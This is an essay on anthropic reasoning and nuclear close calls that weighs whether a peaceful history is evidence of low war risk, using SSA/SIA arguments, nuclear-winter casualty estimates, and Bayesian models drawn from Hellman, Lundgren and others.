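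Reasoning about observation selection effects borrows from cosmology. Life seems to require the constants of physics to fall within narrow ranges. If gravity had been much weaker relative to electromagnetism, for example, galaxies and stars would never have formed. Some people infer that God chose the constants. Others infer that there are many universes with different constants, and that we naturally find ourselves in one that permits life.

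*Nuclear Fine-Tuning*, an undergraduate's essay from 2022, applies the same reasoning to close calls. It starts with four: the crash of a bomber carrying two nuclear bombs in North Carolina in 1961, the B-59 episode, the explosion of a Titan II missile in Arkansas in 1980, and the Norwegian research rocket that the Russians briefly mistook for an attack in 1995. Nobody knows how likely each was to end in catastrophe, so the essay treats each as a coin flip, which makes the chance of four good outcomes 6.25%. General Lee Butler, who once ran the US Strategic Command, attributed the avoidance of nuclear catastrophe to skill, luck and divine intervention, and suspected it was mostly the last.

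Suppose that there are many versions of Earth, that 95% of them had a global nuclear catastrophe before 2020, and that each catastrophe cut the population by 95%. In every hundred worlds, the five peaceful ones would have as many people as five full Earths, and the other 95 would together have as many as 4.75. Slightly more than half of all people would therefore live in peaceful worlds. They would see no failure of deterrence in their history, even though it had failed in 95% of worlds.

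The author argued that if other universes undermine the argument for God from physics, then other worlds also undermine the inference from a peaceful history to a low risk. This doesn't assume that other worlds exist. The author was more than 95% sure of the conditional but only about 60% sure that the worlds are real, and admitted to a philosophical fondness for them.

The essay's historical evidence is weaker than its analogy. In its account of B-59, almost all the crew wanted to fire and Arkhipov alone refused, but no witness described this. A commenter argued that if the bombs in the North Carolina crash were likely to explode, they did explode in many worlds, and in some of those the Americans would have recognised the accident and not gone to war. Many survivors should therefore have an accidental nuclear explosion in their history, but we don't. Another commenter pointed out that a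 bomb falling on farmland would probably have killed fewer people than the one at Hiroshima, so its failure to explode can't be a selection effect.

The author answered that an explosion on American soil in those years would probably have started a war, but agreed it was very strange that none had ever happened. The commenters' argument is stronger. A selection effect can hide only events that would have greatly reduced the number of observers, and thousands of weapons accidents without a nuclear explosion suggest that the weapons were harder to set off than a coin flip implies.

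### What "someone survived" leaves out

The essay's reference class is observers at the same stage of history, meaning people living in the 2020s in worlds that were identical to ours until the first nuclear test in July 1945. The author says the argument doesn't need SSA, because it only describes where people are likely to find themselves. But concluding that a peaceful record can't show whether deterrence works requires comparing how probable that record is if deterrence works and if it doesn't, and that comparison needs a rule about whose observations to count.

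Isaacs and colleagues adapt an example from Ruth Weintraub to show what goes wrong. A fair coin is tossed in front of three people. If it lands heads, one of them sees a red light and two see a green one. If it lands tails, two see red and one sees green. You are one of the three, and you see red. You should think tails twice as probable as heads, even though someone was certain to see red either way.

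In a large enough collection of worlds, somebody would almost certainly survive whether the risk of war was 5% or 95%, so the fact that someone survived is not evidence about the risk. The fact that I am among the survivors is evidence for the lower risk, because survivors are more common if the risk was 5%. If a war kills everyone in its world and there are very many worlds, this evidence favours the lower risk by 19 to 1 under the self-indication assumption (SIA), and by about 10 to 1 under the self-sampling assumption (SSA) with everyone in the reference class.

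Isaacs and colleagues give a more extreme argument against replacing "I" with "someone" when describing the evidence. Suppose there is a one-in-a-million chance that there are 10^100 universes instead of one, and you read a 410-page book of random letters. Someone is far more likely to read exactly that book if there are 10^100 universes. If you had learned only that someone read it, you should now be almost certain that there are 10^100 universes, a conclusion few people would accept from reading a random book.

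### The inverse gambler's fallacy

Taking our world's luck as evidence that there are many worlds, because it seems incredible that a single world could have been so lucky, looks very like the inverse gambler's fallacy, which the philosopher Ian Hacking described in 1987. A gambler walks up to a table, sees a double six, and concludes that there have probably been many rolls that evening. But a double six on this roll is no more probable after a hundred earlier rolls than after none.

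In 2000 Roger White argued that fine-tuning is not evidence for a multiverse. In his view, other universes make it more likely that some universe supports life, but not that this one does. People can't set aside the specific fact that this universe supports life in favour of the vaguer fact that some universe does, even though the second follows from the first. Similarly, if all you know is that someone is ill this morning, that may be some evidence that Adam got drunk last night. It is no longer evidence once you know that you, not Adam, are the one who is ill.

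The same distinction applies to nuclear war. Suppose that each world had a 5% chance of getting through the Cold War. If there is one world, the chance that some world gets through is 5%. If there are a hundred independent worlds, it is 99.4%. Other worlds can therefore explain why some world has a peaceful history for people to study, but not why this one does, because its own chance is 5% however many others there are. Someone who finds this world's survival too lucky to believe would do better to doubt the 5% estimate than to posit more worlds.

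### Replies on behalf of many universes

White's objection is controversial in cosmology, and Isaacs and colleagues reject it. In one of their models there is either one universe, with probability 2/3, or four, with probability 1/3, and each universe has a one-in-ten chance of containing an observer. Finding that you exist raises the odds of four universes by a factor of 4 under SIA and about 3.4 under SSA. Isaacs and colleagues also prove that any rule that meets a few reasonable conditions favours many universes in a simple setting like this.

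They think White wrongly treats "this universe" as a label attached before life appeared. Suppose each universe has a number on the outside that nobody inside can see. The chance that Universe One contains life doesn't depend on how many other universes there are. But you don't know that you are in Universe One. You know only that you are in your own universe, which couldn't have been yours if it had been lifeless.

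Bradley (2009), in *Multiple Universes and Observation Selection Effects*, had made the related point that the inference depends on the procedure that selects a universe for observation. Suppose we change the gambler's story so that he is asleep and the casino wakes him only when someone rolls a double six. The chance that it wakes him is about 3% if there is one roll and 76% if there are fifty, so being awake is now good evidence for many rolls.

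White doubts that we are more like the gambler who was asleep than the one who walked in, because that picture suggests a pool of possible people waiting for a universe to be born into. *Fine Tuning Indexical Evidence* defends his side more technically. On that view, the existence of this universe is background information, and the only question is whether its being fine-tuned adds evidence for a multiverse. The paper sets out a formal way of reasoning with words such as "this" and "here" on which it doesn't. According to *Is the fine-tuning evidence for a multiverse?* (2024), the philosophers' dispute goes back decades but has had little contact with the physicists' discussion of the multiverse.

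We can judge the nuclear version without settling that question, because the adults of 1962 were already alive and aware before the outcome was decided. They could refer to their own world and ask what would happen to it. Its chance of survival did not depend on how many other worlds there were, and the reply about universes with hidden numbers doesn't apply to them.

For people born later, the answer again depends on the rule. Suppose that a world has a 5% chance of getting through, that a war would kill everyone, and that equal numbers of people live before and after. The table shows how far being alive afterwards favours a very large number of worlds over a single one:

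| Rule | Support for many worlds from being alive afterwards |
|---|---|
| SIA | enormous, but no greater than if there had been no danger |
| SSA, with everyone in the reference class | a factor of 1.9 |
| SSA, with only people living afterwards in it | a factor of 20 |

Under SIA, the existence of observers already favours many worlds, and the close calls add nothing. Isaacs and colleagues found the same in their model, where the factor is 4 whether or not life is rare. Under SSA with everyone in the reference class, the factor can't exceed 2, however dangerous the Cold War was. The close calls are strong evidence for other worlds only with the narrow reference class that the anthropic shadow also depends on.

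The many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics makes it harder to say what "this world" means, since a single world in 1962 would have split into many branches. Some branches would be peaceful as long as peace had any chance, so an adult of 1962 could be sure of having successors who survived. But the branches have different weights, which usually serve as probabilities. If they do here, a person on a peaceful branch has the same reason as before to think that war had a small weight. Counting every branch equally would give a different answer. *The Quantum Doomsday Argument* is partly about why equal counting seems right for ordinary observers but wrong for quantum branches.

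## What changes if a nuclear war leaves survivors

The selection argument is strongest if a general nuclear war would have left nobody to look back on it. Most of the calculations so far have assumed this, but it is probably false. If many people would have survived a war in 1962, their descendants would be looking back on it today, and the fact that we are not among them is some evidence that war was unlikely. The strength of that evidence depends mostly on r, the number of later observers after a war as a fraction of the number without one.

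### How many people would be left

The most widely quoted estimate of the death toll comes from the climate scientist Lili Xia and colleagues, who combined models of climate, crops and fisheries in 2022. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins, 2025), a review of extinction risks, reports their headline result as more than five billion deaths from a war between the United States and Russia. In the scenario behind that figure, 4,400 warheads of 100 kilotons each hit cities in seven countries and kill 360 million people. The fires put 150 million tonnes of soot into the upper atmosphere. Temperatures over global cropland fall by up to 14.8°C, and harvests are down by about 90% three or four years later. By the end of the second year, 5.3 billion of the 6.7 billion people in the countries studied have no food.

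That leaves 1.0 to 1.4 billion people alive, or 15–20% of the population, depending on how many of the people killed by the blasts would otherwise have starved. This would be the worst disaster in history, but it would be far from extinction.

The model may overstate the famine because it assumes that people eat all the stored food in the first year, that no country exports any, and that nobody turns to greenhouses, seaweed or hardier crops. But it also ignores radioactive contamination and shortages of fuel and fertiliser, which would make the famine worse. The biggest doubt is how much soot the fires would produce and how widely it would spread. Another team, led by Jon Reisner, expects less soot and a narrower spread, as ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins note. If Reisner's team is right, much of the famine would not happen, and r could be well above a half.

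Congress asked the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, to review the question. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) contains no new modelling and attaches no death toll to any scenario. Its committee found large uncertainties at every step from explosion to famine, especially in how cities burn and how people respond. It also found that many earlier studies had assumed exchanges of tens of thousands of high-yield warheads, which today's stockpiles could not supply. The committee's own largest scenario has 2,000, less than half the number in Xia's. Its remit excluded fallout. Scientists remain divided on the climate effects, according to Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*

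None of these figures is for 1962. The world's arsenals peaked at over 70,000 warheads in the 1980s and have since shrunk to about 12,500. In 1962 the superpowers had well over 25,000, but the great majority were American, and the Soviet Union could deliver few of its own to North America. So r might have been higher or lower than the modern estimate, and it is hard to be confident of anything except that it was not zero.

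We also need to estimate how many people would be alive today, not just two years after a war. *Anthropic Arguments and MAD* raises this question, along with how much the survivors would have rebuilt. Suppose a war in 1962 had left a fifth of the population. The actual population has grown about 2.6-fold since then. If the surviving population had grown by 1% a year, r would now be about 0.15, and at 2% a year it would be about 0.27. The surviving population could also have shrunk. A commenter on *nuclear war tail risk has been exaggerated* argues that most of the danger to humanity's survival from nuclear weapons is indirect, because a war that wrecked the nuclear powers could end international cooperation or lead to the release of biological weapons.

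### How much selection can explain

Let us grant the selection argument its most favourable assumption, the narrow reference class from the previous section. You are a random draw from everyone who lives after the Cold War, in any of its possible histories. If the chance of a general nuclear war was W, the share of these people who find no war behind them is

(1 − W) / (1 − W + W × r).

*Nuclear Fine-Tuning and the Illusion of Teleology* (Reed 2022), the essay on close calls from the previous section, gives the same formula in different notation and explains it with two volcanic islands. One has erupted, leaving ten people, and the other has not erupted and has twenty. Half the islands have erupted, but only a third of the islanders live on one that has.

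If W = 0.9, ten of a hundred possible Cold Wars stay peaceful, and together those ten have ten Earths' worth of people today. If r = 0.1, the other ninety have nine Earths' worth, so 10 people in 19, or 53%, live in a history without a nuclear war. If r = 0.5, the ninety have forty-five Earths' worth, and the share falls to 18%.

The last column of the table shows how strongly a peaceful record favours a W of 10% over a W of 90%, on the same assumption.

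| r | See no war if W = 10% | See no war if W = 50% | See no war if W = 90% | Support for 10% over 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% | none |
| 0.01 | 99.9% | 99% | 92% | 1.1 to 1 |
| 0.1 | 99% | 91% | 53% | 1.9 to 1 |
| 0.2 | 98% | 83% | 36% | 2.7 to 1 |
| 0.5 | 95% | 67% | 18% | 5.2 to 1 |
| 1 | 90% | 50% | 10% | 9 to 1 |

The claim that survival is no evidence about the risk is true only in the first row. With r at 0.2, roughly what Xia's figures suggest, most people would have a war in their past if W were 90%. Under the self-indication assumption, the last column would be 9 to 1 in every row, because only the number of people in peaceful histories matters.

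Most people have a war in their past once W exceeds 1 / (1 + r). This threshold is 83% if r is 0.2, and about 95% if r is 0.05, as Reed assumes. A commenter on *Nuclear war anthropics* made the same point without numbers, arguing that if there were many near misses, there should also be many half-destroyed histories with people living in them, and that those people would eventually outnumber us.

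### The view from a targeted country

A defender of the selection argument can reply that "we" are not a sample of all humanity. Tegmark (2022), in *Why I think there's a one-in-six chance...*, estimated the risk of a major war between the United States and Russia by multiplying three guesses: 30% that Russia would use a nuclear weapon in Ukraine, 80% that NATO would answer with a conventional strike on Russia, and 70% that all-out war would follow. Citing Xia and colleagues, he added that nuclear winter would kill about 99% of Russians, Americans, Europeans and Chinese.

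In a discussion of that estimate, one participant argued that a longer list of near misses should make us more confident that de-escalation works. Another replied that surviving several rounds of Russian roulette does not make the game safe. If a nuclear war would kill 99% of Americans and Europeans, people alive in 2022 would most likely find that no nuclear winter had occurred, however large the risk had been.

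Nobody gave a page reference when asked for the source of the 99% figure. It appears to be the fall in available food in the second year after the war, which in one version of the scenario was 98.8% in the United States, 99.0% in Russia and 99.5% in China, but 89% in Britain. Nearly everyone would die in a country that lost 99% of its food and could import none, so the figure is fair for countries that get no help.

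The reply's arithmetic is right. With r = 0.01, even a 90% chance of war leaves 92% of later Americans with a peaceful past, so an American should treat the peaceful record as almost no evidence about the risk. But New Zealand would suffer much less than most countries, so its r might be close to 1. A New Zealander should then count the same record as evidence of about 9 to 1 for the lower risk, even though both people live in the same world and have access to the same information.

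One commenter on *Nuclear war anthropics* accepts this, and gives the example of a family that has owned a shop in Washington for three generations. The absence of war is weaker evidence for them than for someone whose ancestors lived in New Zealand. The commenter adds that if the New Zealander passes on the good news, the family should discount it as they would the claims of a drug company that might hide bad results. But the New Zealander would report a war as readily as peace, although after a war the family would not be there to hear it. Thomas's argument about Jack and Jill applies here, and the two should agree once they have pooled what they know. They do agree if each counts everyone in the world instead of only their compatriots, because they then use the same r.

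Counting only people who think about such questions also makes r smaller. The commenter who guessed that a war with a billion deaths would leave a tenth as many such people reasoned that it would destroy universities, keep the survivors busy and perhaps prevent a global internet. That may well be right, but if we can count only people who study observation selection effects, we could also count only those who study them in English, or who have read about Arkhipov. Each restriction makes r smaller and the peaceful record less informative, and it isn't clear where to stop.

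### Why the Cold War stayed cold

The blog post *Anthropics doesn’t explain why the Cold War stayed Cold* takes this narrowing to its limit. King George VI had five siblings. Nobody would explain why he didn't have more by saying that we are more likely to live in a world where he had five. But suppose we count everything a person knows as evidence. You now know that he had five, so nobody with exactly your knowledge lives in a history where he had six. A sixth sibling would then rule out observers like you just as a nuclear war would, and selection would explain the number of siblings as well as it explains the peace.

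One commenter answered that the number of nuclear wars strongly affects how many people are able to ask about them, while the number of royal siblings barely affects how many people can ask about those. Another imagined 101 people in dark rooms, with 100 in a "no World War III" group and one in the other group. A coin toss decides whether the king gets a cloned sibling, and everyone learns the result. The result doesn't change each person's odds of being in the large group, which remain 100 to 1.

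These replies show that a nuclear war differs from an extra sibling, because only the war moves r away from 1. But the size of the difference depends on how far r is from 1, and the difference disappears if we define observers by what they know.

The blogger also asks why the two World Wars happened if we tend to find ourselves in histories without great setbacks. This objection is weaker, because the Second World War killed roughly 3% of the world's population, so r was about 0.97 and selection would remove the war from very few people's pasts. A commenter raises a better test, the case of Native Americans. By the selection argument, someone born into a Native American people is more likely to live in a history where Europeans never colonised the Americas. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins cite an estimate that epidemics killed 90% of the indigenous population, which makes r about 0.1 at the time.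 Yet millions of people today have that catastrophe in their past and know it happened.

The remaining objection is that selection doesn't count as an explanation of the peace. Suppose someone is soaked by a sprinkler and asks why they are wet. They wouldn't be asking if they were dry, but that doesn't explain how they got wet. Similarly, anyone puzzled by the peace wants to know whether it was a coincidence or whether they had misjudged the danger, and selection doesn't help with either question. A commenter added that Martian historians who asked how the Earth avoided destroying itself could not use our existence as an answer. Someone replied that Martians should be more surprised than we are, since most observers find their own planet intact and other planets may not be. That may explain a difference in surprise, but the causes of the peace are the same whether we or the Martians are asking.

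A simpler explanation for the peaceful outcomes is that the estimates may have been much too high. A commenter on *Nuclear war anthropics* argued similarly that people who needed a miracle to survive should expect it to have been the smallest one that was enough. If each of Galef's ten incidents had a 25% chance of war, all ten would end peacefully about 6% of the time. If r is 0.2, selection raises the share of later people who see that outcome to 23%. If W was instead 10%, the share would be 98%.

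### Wars that selection could not hide

Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. Selection affects this observation much less than it affects the absence of a general nuclear war, because a war with one or a few weapons leaves nearly everyone alive. Even the smallest regional war that Xia and colleagues modelled, with a hundred weapons of 15 kilotons each, kills 27 million people directly and leaves 255 million without food. Together, these people are about 4% of the population, so r is 0.96.

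If the chance of limited use had been 5% a year, the chance of 81 years without any would be about 1.57%. Selection with r at 0.96 would raise the share of people who see such a record only to 1.63%. At 1% a year, the chance of such a record would be 44%. The absence of limited use therefore favours 1% a year over 5% by about 28 to 1, and selection barely reduces that ratio.

A defender of that argument can answer that limited use would not have stayed limited. If every use of a nuclear weapon grew into a general war that killed everyone, survivors would never find limited use in their history. This defense depends heavily on the chance of escalation. Tegmark's second and third guesses combine to give 56%, which is at the pessimistic end. One critic in the comments put the same two steps at 50% and 10%, which gives 5%.

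Suppose there was a 90% chance that somebody would use a nuclear weapon during the Cold War. Out of 100 possible histories, ten would have no nuclear use and, using Tegmark's figure, about 40 would have limited use that stops there. Even if nobody survived in the other 50, only one in five people living later would be in a history with no nuclear use. For most of them to be in such a history, at least 89% of first uses would have to end in a war that left no survivors.

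The selection argument requires both that any first use of nuclear weapons would almost certainly have escalated and that the resulting war would have left very few people alive. The evidence for the second claim is poor, and the first is guesswork. Escalation might have been more likely in 1962 than in Ukraine sixty years later, but nobody knows how Washington would have responded to a nuclear torpedo fired by the Soviet submarine B-59.

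### Looking for missing coincidences

If selection has removed some disasters from our past, it might have left a detectable pattern. In *Anthropic signature*, Armstrong imagines that civilisation can be destroyed only by a large pandemic during a large recession, when governments are too weak to respond. He assumes that pandemics and recessions are independent. Survivors would find large pandemics and large recessions in their past, but never both at once. Small pandemics and small recessions would still look unrelated. So Armstrong suggests looking for kinds of disaster that are uncorrelated when small and anticorrelated when large.

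Sandberg worked out the simplest case in the comments. Two disasters each have an independent 50% chance of happening, and both together are fatal. Of the four equally likely outcomes, survivors see three: neither disaster, only the first, or only the second. Each disaster appears in a third of surviving histories, and the two never appear together. Survivors therefore see a correlation of −0.5, although the true correlation is zero. It is not −1 because a third of surviving histories contain neither disaster.

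The correlation would be weaker if some observers survived both disasters. If a fifth as many observers remain after both strike, the correlation across all observers' histories is −0.33. It is also weaker when disasters are rare. Sandberg's general formula for the correlation is −1 / (N + 1), where a history with neither disaster is N times as likely as a history with a particular one. If each disaster appears in one surviving history in twenty, N is 18 and the correlation is only about −0.05.

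Armstrong's idea resembles the empty corner on the crater chart, but the missing events here are coincidences, not single disasters. A commenter called it an example of Berkson's paradox, in which two unrelated things seem negatively correlated because of how the sample was selected. Sandberg said insurers usually find the reverse, since large losses tend to arrive together.

For nuclear history, Sandberg suggested comparing periods of high tension between the superpowers with mishaps in the control of their weapons. If a serious mishap during a severe crisis would usually have been fatal, survivors should find the two together less often than they would expect by chance. But even without this selection effect, we would expect very few coincidences. Suppose that severe crises occur in 4% of years and serious mishaps in 10%, independently. In the 77 years since the first Soviet nuclear test,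 we would then expect 0.3 years with both, and the chance of finding none would be 73%. At the usual 5% standard, it would take about 750 years without a coincidence to make chance an unlikely explanation.

Ordinary causes could also produce a correlation in either direction. Crews may be more careful during a crisis, or forces on alert may have more accidents because more of them are moving around. The record contains at least one bad coincidence. On 27 October 1962, at the height of the Cuban missile crisis, a submarine had flat batteries, no contact with Moscow and a captain who may have thought the war had started.

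One commenter on Armstrong's post raised another problem. If the two kinds of disaster were independent and common enough for the anticorrelation to show clearly, a fatal coincidence of the two would probably happen soon.

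## Estimating the chance of war from a list of close calls

The record is too short to show traces of selection, so any estimate of the danger has to come from the close calls themselves. Assigning each one a probability of war and multiplying the chances of avoiding it raises Julia Galef's puzzle again. A 25% chance of war sounds reasonable for any one near miss, but it implies only a 5.6% chance of avoiding war through ten of them, and 0.3% through twenty. Toby Ord told her that very little had been written about how to estimate the probability of past events when we already know their outcomes.

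If each of the ten incidents had a 25% chance of becoming a war, the chance of all ten ending peacefully would be 5.6%, or about one in eighteen. Events that unlikely are common, so we may just have been lucky, but a simpler explanation is that the guesses were too high. At 5% per incident, all ten would end peacefully 60% of the time, so the record favours 5% over 25% by about 11 to 1. With twenty peaceful incidents, the ratio would be 113 to 1.

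The outcomes of these cases may also have been linked. Suppose the leaders of the nuclear powers were either so cautious that no crisis could become a war or so reckless that each crisis had a 50% chance of becoming one, and that both were equally likely. Then any one crisis, considered in advance, has a 25% chance of becoming a war, yet there is about a 50% chance that ten in a row end peacefully. Galef's estimate could therefore be right for each past incident considered in advance, but it would be too high for the next one. Ten peaceful endings almost rule out reckless leaders, so the chance that an eleventh crisis becomes a war is about 0.05%.

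The remaining possible explanation is observation selection. As the previous section showed, it has little effect unless a war would have left very few people alive, and we cannot use it to predict how the next crisis will turn out.

### Two unknowns

A simple model shows how much a list of close calls can tell us. It is the supervolcano model with crises in place of eruptions and 1 − w in place of Q. Divide the nuclear age into N periods, each with the same chance P of a crisis, and give every crisis the same chance w of becoming a general nuclear war. The likelihood of a history with k crises and no war is then proportional to

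P^k × (1 − P)^(N − k) × (1 − w)^k.

The last factor treats the absence of war as ordinary evidence, as the game with two guns suggests we should.

P and w appear in separate factors, so we can estimate them separately. Suppose that before looking at the record we consider every value of P between 0 and 1 equally likely, and the same for w. To find the average value of w afterwards, weight each value by its likelihood:

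mean of w = ∫ w(1 − w)^k dw ÷ ∫ (1 − w)^k dw = 1/(k + 2),

where both integrals run from 0 to 1. The same method gives (k + 1)/(N + 2) for P. The estimated chance of war per period is the product,

(k + 1) / ((k + 2)(N + 2)).

If the Cuban missile crisis is the only close call in N = 80 years, the yearly chance of a crisis, P, is 2/82 and the chance that a crisis leads to war, w, is 1/3. Multiplying them gives an estimated chance of war of 0.8% a year. With ten crises on the list, P rises to 11/82 but w falls to 1/12, so the estimate is 1.1% a year. A longer list would barely raise it, because the product of P and w is always less than 1/82, or 1.2%.

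If someone is certain that w is 25%, nothing in the record can change that figure, so each extra crisis raises their estimate of the risk of war. The estimate is 0.6% a year with one crisis and 3.4% with ten.

Most people are between these extremes. We can represent a belief about w as a record of imaginary earlier crises. Someone who holds the 25% estimate loosely might reason as though they had seen four crises, one of which ended in war, while someone who holds it firmly might reason as though they had seen forty, ten of which did. The table gives the resulting chance of war per year.

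| Belief about w before looking at the record | 1 crisis in 80 years | 10 crises | 20 crises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any value equally likely | 0.8% | 1.1% | 1.2% |
| About 25%, loosely held | 0.5% | 1.0% | 1.1% |
| About 25%, firmly held | 0.6% | 2.7% | 4.3% |
| Exactly 25%, with no doubt at all | 0.6% | 3.4% | 6.4% |

People who disagree about whether the list of near misses is alarming therefore mostly disagree about how well anyone knew w beforehand. A long list means that crises are common and either that people are good at getting out of them, as in the top two rows, or that we have been lucky, as in the bottom two. Galef's puzzle arises only in the bottom rows, and her willingness to doubt her guesses puts her nearer the top.

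Someone who thinks survival is no evidence about w would drop the factor (1 − w)^k. If they started with every value of w equally likely, they would still estimate w at 50% after ten peaceful crises and the chance of war at 6.7% a year.

The figure of about 1% in the top row depends heavily on the starting assumption, or prior, and no prior is neutral with so few data. Statisticians often represent ignorance with a different prior, the Jeffreys prior, which gives more weight to values near 0 and 1. With ten crises, it gives about 0.6% a year instead of 1.1%.

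### What breaks the model

The model assumes that P and w stay the same for eighty years, which is false. In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, Hellman estimates that the worst month of the 1962 crisis accounted for more than a tenth of the risk over the decades before and after it, though it was only 0.13% of the period. He still uses a constant rate for the future, because nobody knows when the next such month will come.

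The present may be one of the more dangerous periods. In October 2022 Hellman estimated that the war in Ukraine had raised the risk from one pull of the trigger in Russian roulette every fifteen years to about one a year, or a 17% annual chance of a major nuclear war. The fighting went on for at least three more years. At that rate the world had a 58% chance of getting through three years without such a war, so the outcome barely counts against his estimate. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *It is now 85 seconds to midnight* (2026), military operations took place in three theatres in 2025 with nuclear weapons in the background. The record of the past eighty years, which were calmer on average, may be a poor guide to the risk in years like these.

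It is also hard to decide what counts as one near miss. On 27 October 1962, the day American ships forced B-59 to the surface, an American U-2 spy plane got lost over the Arctic and strayed into Soviet airspace. Soviet fighters went up to intercept it, and the American fighters sent to protect it carried nuclear air-to-air missiles. About an hour later, a Soviet missile shot down another U-2 over Cuba and killed the pilot. Kennedy and his advisers had agreed four days earlier to attack any site that shot down a U-2, but he held back. Someone compiling a list could count these events as one near miss, or as four if the list also includes the crisis itself. The events were not independent, since a nuclear explosion at sea would have made Kennedy's restraint over Cuba much less likely.

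The way close calls are counted hardly matters for someone in the top row of the table. But if someone assigns a fixed 25% chance of war to every entry, splitting one crisis into four entries raises their estimate of the danger considerably, even though the history is the same.

The incidents also differed in how dangerous they were. If one of ten had a 25% chance of becoming a war and the other nine had 1% each, all ten would end peacefully 69% of the time, so the absence of war would not be puzzling. Galef said she would have put 25% on "a lot of those" cases, so this difference in risk may be most of the answer to her question.

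Finally, we can estimate w from past crises only because the model assumes that w is the same in every crisis. If each crisis instead had its own danger, drawn independently from a distribution we already knew, we could learn nothing about the eleventh crisis from ten peaceful endings. Real crises involve the same few governments and similar weapons and procedures, but they differ in who is in charge, so we should learn something from past crises, but less than the model implies.

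### The coin that teeters on its edge

Martin Hellman has done much to quantify these risks. He compares each year since 1955 to a coin toss in which heads means a nuclear war. When he wrote his chapter, the coin had come up tails sixty-six times in a row. That run alone isn't enough to distinguish a small risk from a tiny one. But if the coin had teetered on its edge during one of the tosses before it fell, we would suspect that heads was a real possibility. Hellman writes that the coin did teeter in 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis.

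He supports the idea with the history of Concorde. Until July 2000 the supersonic airliner had never had a fatal crash, so it looked like the safest aircraft in the world. Then a tyre hit debris on the runway and burst, rupturing a fuel tank. The fuel caught fire and the plane crashed. Concorde's tyres had already been failing at ten to a hundred times the rate of other airliners' tyres, and more than a tenth of those failures had punctured a fuel tank. Anyone who had studied these partial failures could have seen the danger before anybody died.

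The analogy is good, but we also need to know how much a teetering coin should change our estimate of the risk. Suppose a crisis becomes a general nuclear war in two steps. Somebody orders a nuclear weapon made ready for use, and events then escalate to war. Suppose also that, before looking at the record, we treat every probability as equally likely for each step. If ten crises occurred without a war and none reached the first step, the estimate of w, the chance that a crisis becomes a war, is 4.2%. If one reached it, the estimate is 5.6%, and if five did, 7.1%. So a near miss is evidence of danger, as Hellman says, but each one that stops short of war is also evidence that the second step is unlikely. The figures depend on how we define the steps and how many we include, since each extra step lowers the starting estimate.

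Engineers could also estimate the later links in Concorde's case, from leak to fire and from fire to crash, by studying other aircraft, but nuclear history has no equivalent. Hellman suggests using war games that got out of hand instead, such as one in 2018 that ended in global nuclear war, according to the general then in charge of American nuclear forces. But nobody dies in a war game, and players may escalate because it is more interesting or because the organisers want to see what happens. War games are therefore weak evidence about the last links, though there is nothing closer to real data.

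In his first analysis, published in 2008, Hellman considered only wars that might grow out of a crisis over Cuba. *Optional Reading on Risk Analysis and The Cuban Missile Crisis*, a handout he wrote for his Stanford students, sets out the calculation. Between 1960 and 2010 he found three events that could have led to such a crisis: the American missiles in Turkey, President Reagan's threat in the 1980s to blockade Cuba again, and the plan for missile defences in Eastern Europe. Three events in 50 years is a rate of 6% a year. One of the three led to an actual crisis, which puts the chance of a crisis at 2% a year. He put the chance that such a crisis would lead to the use of a nuclear weapon at between 10% and 50%. Multiplying this by the 2% gives a 0.2% to 1% chance per year of nuclear use, before considering whether it would grow into a full-scale war.

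The first two numbers are based on small counts, three and one, and the last comes from people who were present.

### Kennedy's odds

Kennedy's speechwriter, Theodore Sorensen, reported that the president put the odds of war during the crisis at "somewhere between one out of three and even". McGeorge Bundy, his national security adviser, thought they were about one in a hundred. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, remembered leaving the White House one evening and fearing he would not live to see another Saturday. Douglas Dillon, the treasury secretary, saw no real risk of a nuclear exchange.

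Some of this disagreement may come from different readings of the question. The handout notes that the men might have meant a conventional war between the superpowers, the first use of a nuclear weapon or an all-out exchange. Kennedy's estimate also changed from day to day, as Lundgren (2013) points out in *What Are the Odds*. And nobody in Washington knew about the nuclear torpedoes. Soviet troops in Cuba also had short-range nuclear weapons to use against an invasion, a possibility that nobody in Washington had thought about enough. Hellman discounts the optimists for this reason. But we also know that the crisis ended peacefully, which Kennedy could not have known, and that should bring his figure down.

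Lundgren calculates how much the peaceful outcome should lower the estimated risk. He gives equal weight to Kennedy's and Bundy's estimates, which results in a starting estimate of 21.3% for the chance that the crisis would lead to a deliberate nuclear war. In his model, such a war needs a trigger, like an American invasion of Cuba, and half of these triggers would lead to nuclear war. Because there was no invasion and no war, the estimate falls to 11.5%. He then assumes that all the other crises of the Cold War together carried as much risk as another Cuban crisis. Since they also ended peacefully, the estimate falls to 7.5%.

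These drops are large because Lundgren's prior is weak. It has about the weight of a single imaginary crisis, so one crisis that ends peacefully nearly halves the estimate. If the prior had the weight of ten crises, the peaceful end of the Cuban crisis would have lowered the 21.3% only to about 19.4%. Lundgren calls the Cuban crisis free of major provocations, but he also tries treating it as a series of minor provocations, including the hunt for the submarines. This raises his estimate of the risk of deliberate war over the whole Cold War from 14.3% to 19.7%.

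### False alarms

Most of the danger in Lundgren's calculation comes from mishaps rather than deliberate decisions. Alan Phillips, a retired radiologist and campaigner against nuclear weapons, had compiled a list of twenty American incidents that might have started a war by accident. He guessed that the Soviet side had about as many, and that each might have had a 1% chance of causing a war, or even 10%. The chance of getting through all forty incidents without a war would be about two in three if each carried a 1% risk, and about one in sixty-eight if each carried a 10% risk.

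Lundgren replaces the guess with a calculation. He weights each mishap by how easily someone could have mistaken it for an attack. False warnings of incoming missiles get the most weight, because leaders would have had fifteen minutes or less to decide what to do. The weights add up to about a hundred units, and he counts one actual mistake, on 26 September 1983, when Soviet satellites registered a reflection of the sun as five American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the lieutenant colonel on duty, told his superiors it was a false alarm, although he had no hard evidence.

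Whether this was a mistake is debatable, since Petrov got the answer right. Lundgren counts it as one because the system had reported an attack that wasn't happening and Petrov broke with procedure to dismiss it. Counting it raises the estimated chance of a nuclear war by mishap during the Cold War from 14.6% to 34.9%.

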